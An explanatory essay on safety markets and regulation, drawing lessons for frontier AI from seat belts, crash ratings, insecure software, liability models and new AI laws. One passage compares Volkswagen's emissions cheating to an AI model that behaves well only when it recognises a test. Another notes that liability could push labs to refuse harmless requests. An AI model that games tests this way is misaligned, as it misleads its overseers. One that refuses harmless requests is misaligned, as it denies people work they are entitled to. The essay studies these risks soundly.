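### From Ford's seat belts to crash tests

Ford made safety a main selling point of its 1956 cars. Seat belts were a $9 option, according to The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, a museum's catalogue entry. The University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) reports that 14% of Ford buyers chose the safety package. The campaign didn't increase sales, and many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to another of the museum's entries, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*

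The evidence for that conclusion was thin. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* points out that Ford neither gained nor lost sales against Chevrolet, its main rival. One buyer in seven also paid extra for protection, even though buyers in 1956 could compare makes by price and horsepower but not by the chance of surviving a crash.

In the United States, car safety regulations came before government crash ratings. MarkLines' *NCAP (New Car Assessment Program) Overview and Trends* dates the first regulations to 1968 models and the first ratings to 1979 models. The ratings were meant to make carmakers compete to exceed the legal minimum. The US Government Accountability Office showed in *Vehicle Safety* (2005) that average ratings did improve.

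Europe's crash-test programme, Euro NCAP, began publishing results in 1997. The European Commission reports that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. Part of this difference may be because people who buy highly rated cars drive more carefully. Carmakers were very hostile to the programme at first, but several later advertised their star ratings.

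Demand accounts for only part of the improvement in car safety. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 American lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts. The government had required carmakers to fit belts since the 1968 models, yet only about one in seven Americans wore one in 1984, the year New York passed the first state law requiring their use.

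Ratings did less for people outside the car. NHTSA's crashworthiness tests rate how well a vehicle protects its occupants, while the Australian, European and Japanese programmes that the Accountability Office examined also tested pedestrian safety. Buyers who choose a heavy car for their own safety can also increase the danger to others, and they pay nothing for doing so. Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer estimated in *Pounds That Kill* (2014) that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death in the struck car by 47%.

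In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Owners had little reason to notice, since other people breathed the fumes. Researchers discovered the problem by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. An AI model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pose the same problem, but unlike Volkswagen, its developer might not know about it.

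### Decades of insecure software

The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that systems often fail because the people who could protect them don't bear the losses. For example, when customers disputed cash machine withdrawals, American banks had the burden of proof. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. Countries differ in other ways, but this is fairly good evidence that liability affects how well companies spend money on security, as well as how much.

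Anderson also borrowed the economist Hal Varian's example that people might pay $100 to protect their own computer from a virus, but few would pay even $1 to stop criminals from using that computer to attack Amazon.

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb calculated in 2002 how much a company should spend on security if it counts only its own losses. For two broad types of risk, the answer was never more than about 37% of the expected loss. Tsoy notes that his formula for AI accidents is mathematically identical to one of theirs. If a company expects to lose $1 million a year to break-ins and its customers another $4 million, the company would spend at most about $370,000. If it had to bear the full $5 million, it might spend up to $1.8 million.

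Buyers couldn't tell secure software from insecure software, so they had no reason to pay more for the secure kind. Software makers could seek official certification, but they chose and paid the laboratory, and Anderson observed that they could look for a lenient one.

Even an honest laboratory would have struggled, because attackers have the advantage. Anderson used an example like this to show why. Suppose a program has a million flaws, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 100 million hours will find about 95,000, but there is only about a 10% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them.

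Publicity later put some pressure on software makers. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that a maker became about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a flaw was public. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal found in 2007 that the announcement of a flaw cost its maker about 0.6% of its market value on average. In 2002, after a series of damaging attacks, Microsoft halted much of its work on Windows for about two months to look for security flaws. All these responses followed publicized flaws or attacks. Governments have since turned to law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets minimum security requirements for products that contain software, and its main duties apply from December 2027.

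| Market | Can buyers now judge safety? | Does someone make producers count harm to outsiders? | Closest problem in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Largely, where inspectors are consistent | Seldom necessary | Reliability on common tasks |
| Cars | Partly, through crash ratings | Partly, through laws | Accidents that hurt the buyer and bystanders |
| Software | Mostly not | Only recently, and in part | Misuse, rare failures and hidden goals |

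Software security resembles frontier AI most closely, because attackers search for rare failures, products change often and many victims never bought the product. AI has one advantage over older software, which is that a lab running a model on its own servers can repair it for every customer at once. The lab can't do that with an open-weight model.

### Informing buyers or charging labs

The economic model of two labs by Zhang and colleagues can compare these remedies. Certification raises the share of users who understand the evidence about reliability. Liability works through costs. If the reliable AI model prevents harm worth *d* per user, and the law makes labs pay a share *m* of such harm, selling the reliable model saves a lab *md*. The extra cost of running it falls from *c* to

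c − md

The table shows the highest development cost a lab would accept if its rival sells the basic model and neither lab pays for certification. It uses the same invented values as before (t = 1, v = 1.2, ℓ = 0.1, c = 0.3).

| Users who understand the evidence | Liability avoided per user (md) | Highest development cost the lab would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | None |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.07 |
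| 90% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.38 |

Liability of 0.6 would get a lab to spend up to 0.07 even if users understood nothing, which is its great advantage for qualities that buyers can't judge. But somebody still has to discover the harm and trace it to the lab.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, which would reduce liability for a lab that passes an audit. That should work if the audit is demanding, but if it is easy to pass, the lab would face less liability and users would learn nothing about its safety.

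A minimum standard would ban the basic model. Compared with a market where both labs sell it, society gains if

v − ℓ − c > 2F

where F is the cost of developing the reliable model, which both labs now have to pay. The left side is 0.8 in the example, so the standard is worthwhile if F is below 0.40. If F were 0.45, both labs would still make a small profit and stay in business, although society would be 0.10 worse off than without the standard. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer standards for particular uses, such as medicine, where mistakes are costly for almost every user. People who use AI to brainstorm may be better off with something quick and cheap.

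### Should the lab pay, or its customer?

Suppose a clinic uses an AI model whose answers are wrong 10% of the time, and each error costs a patient $1,000. A doctor can catch half of the errors by checking every answer, which costs $20 per answer. Checking saves patients $50 per answer on average, so the clinic will check if it is liable for the errors. If only the lab is liable, the clinic may not check, but the lab has a reason to make the model more accurate. Once the error rate falls to 3%, checking saves only $15 per answer and is no longer worth the $20.

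*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) analyses this choice with an economic model. In the model, making the user liable is best only when it leads the user to check the AI and those checks are essential. As the technology improves, making the developer liable becomes the better choice. Progress can also do harm along the way, because users may stop checking while the checks are still worth having. Better human checkers can also do harm, by giving the developer less reason to improve the AI.

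The EU has moved towards developer liability. De Chiara and colleagues note that its revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI, and that injured people don't have to prove the producer was at fault. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They protect any individual, including a bystander, who suffers injury or certain kinds of property damage. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms of service.

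The EU's product liability rules don't cover purely financial losses, so someone who loses money through bad tax advice can't claim compensation under them. It is also unclear when a wrong answer makes a chatbot a defective product, because under the directive's preamble, information as such is not a product. The EU has withdrawn a separate AI liability proposal that would have covered more kinds of harm.

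American law is less clear. De Chiara and colleagues note that courts have not yet decided whether the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post also protects AI companies when a model generates false information. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The companies involved agreed to settle the following January, so there was no final ruling on who should pay.

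### How strict should a standard be?

Tsoy also examines what rules would do when a lab can't recover enough of the benefit of safety training from the firms that use its AI model. In the earlier ten-firm example, a standard requiring the training leaves the lab $500,000 worse off and the firms $2.5 million better off.

If a stricter standard required training that costs $20 million and saves each firm $700,000, the lab would recover half of the savings, or $3.5 million, and lose $16.5 million. If its other profits from these firms were smaller than that loss, it would leave the market, and the firms would lose the AI model. Tsoy finds that a moderate standard for the lab always helps the industry and its customers as long as the firms still do some safety training, but that a very strict one could drive the lab out.

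A subsidy avoids this danger. In the first example, a subsidy of slightly more than $500,000 would persuade the lab to do the training, and a tax of about $50,000 on each firm would fund it. The hard part for a government would be working out which training the lab would have done anyway.

A rule can also apply to the firms' finished products. If the products already meet the rule, it has no effect. Otherwise, both the firms and the lab do at least as much safety training as before, though firms may decide that AI is no longer worth using. These results depend on Tsoy's assumptions. He notes that Laufer and colleagues, using different ones, found that weak rules could backfire. He also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, for which enforcement would be hardest.

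### Removing the prize for being first

Liability alone may not stop two labs from releasing untested models. Choi and colleagues conclude that governments would also need to weaken the advantage of being first or make the labs' models less alike. In the earlier example with correct liability, perfect tests and shared risks, both labs are sure to test before release only if the leader keeps less than about 71% of the market after its rival arrives. The limit rises to about 81% when the risks are unrelated.

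Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which would give customers an alternative to the leader. They also suggest more computing power and data for academic researchers, who might develop different kinds of AI. Supporting open-weight models has a serious drawback, because nobody can withdraw a released model that turns out to be unsafe.

They accept that governments may be unable to change these conditions much, especially when each lab races because it fears that the other will. In that case, they see a role for direct risk-based rules, such as the EU's AI Act. They also cite Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who find that taxing AI companies for expected harm isn't enough when regulators can't observe what the companies believe about the risks. Their alternative is a two-stage policy that governs a model's testing and then its public release.

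### What the new laws tell a buyer

California, New York and the EU have passed laws that apply to developers of frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by then. Choi and colleagues mention a European Commission proposal to delay parts of the AI Act, which mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring.

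| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In effect | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | In effect, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| What buyers can learn | The lab's safety framework and a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks | The lab's safety framework and annual reports from a new state office | For downstream firms, the model's capabilities and limits; for everyone, a summary of the training data |
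| What officials learn | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Serious incidents with the most powerful models, and technical documents on request |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

None of these laws gives a bank a failure rate that it can compare between labs. Under SB 53, each lab writes its own framework, as if restaurants had to display their cleaning policies but not their inspection scores. Its main protections also concern catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These disclosures matter to the public, but a bank can learn little from them about how often a model will misread a contract.

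SB 53 makes some statements by labs more trustworthy. It prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. A lab that redacts a published document has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. But California will publish only anonymised summaries of incidents, so buyers won't learn which lab had the most.

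The EU's law is more useful to downstream firms because it requires labs to give them enough information to understand what a model can and can't do. Its fines are also much larger. A $1 million fine equals roughly eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, whereas an EU fine of 3% of the company's revenue for the first nine months of that year would be about $1 billion.

### Governments as customers

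Governments can create demand for safety by buying it. In the mid-1980s, when few cars had airbags, the agency that buys cars for the US government ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver-side airbags. The order gave Ford a reason to pay the fixed costs of engineering and testing the airbag, and Ford could then sell the same car to other buyers.

Tomei and colleagues list purchasing standards among the market mechanisms that could make AI safer, along with insurance, audits and investors' own checks, but they don't claim that market forces alone can protect society. Purchasing rules suit AI well where most of the cost lies in development. If a government pays for a model with better protection against hijacking, the lab can offer the same model to hospitals at little extra cost. But the lab could instead build a special version for the government and leave everyone else's model unchanged, so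 the contract would have to cover the standard product.

In April 2025 the White House told federal agencies to test AI before using it for high-impact decisions, such as those that affect people's rights or safety. Such testing helps an agency choose a model that suits its work, but it gives labs little reason to reduce harm elsewhere. Governments also have interests of their own, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

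### What these remedies cost

Rules with fixed costs burden small companies most. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 1% of revenue at a lab with $500 million in annual revenue and half at a lab with $10 million. SB 53 therefore reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption protects new competitors, but a small lab can still build a dangerous model.

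Rules can also slow the adoption of useful AI. If a tool would save a group of hospitals $1 million a month, six months of extra testing costs them $6 million in lost savings and is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than that. Zhang and colleagues add that heavy liability could lead labs to refuse harmless requests. Public inspection costs money too. New York City set aside $3.2 million to introduce restaurant grades, which increased its food safety budget by about 19%, according to Ho and colleagues. Inspectors of frontier models would also need scarcer skills than restaurant inspectors do.

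Companies may also learn to satisfy inspectors without becoming safer. Critics of American crash ratings argue that carmakers tune their cars for one severe frontal collision, although most serious injuries happen in less violent crashes. After major cyberattacks, the US government began requiring its software suppliers to sign a statement that they followed secure development practices. The White House budget office withdrew the general requirement in January 2026, arguing that the requirement had put compliance ahead of real security.

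Unannounced tests on models in everyday use would be harder to prepare for, like the road tests of Volkswagen's cars. But while anyone can test a car on the road, a regulator would need a lab's cooperation, or a legal right of access, to see how the lab's models behave with real customers.
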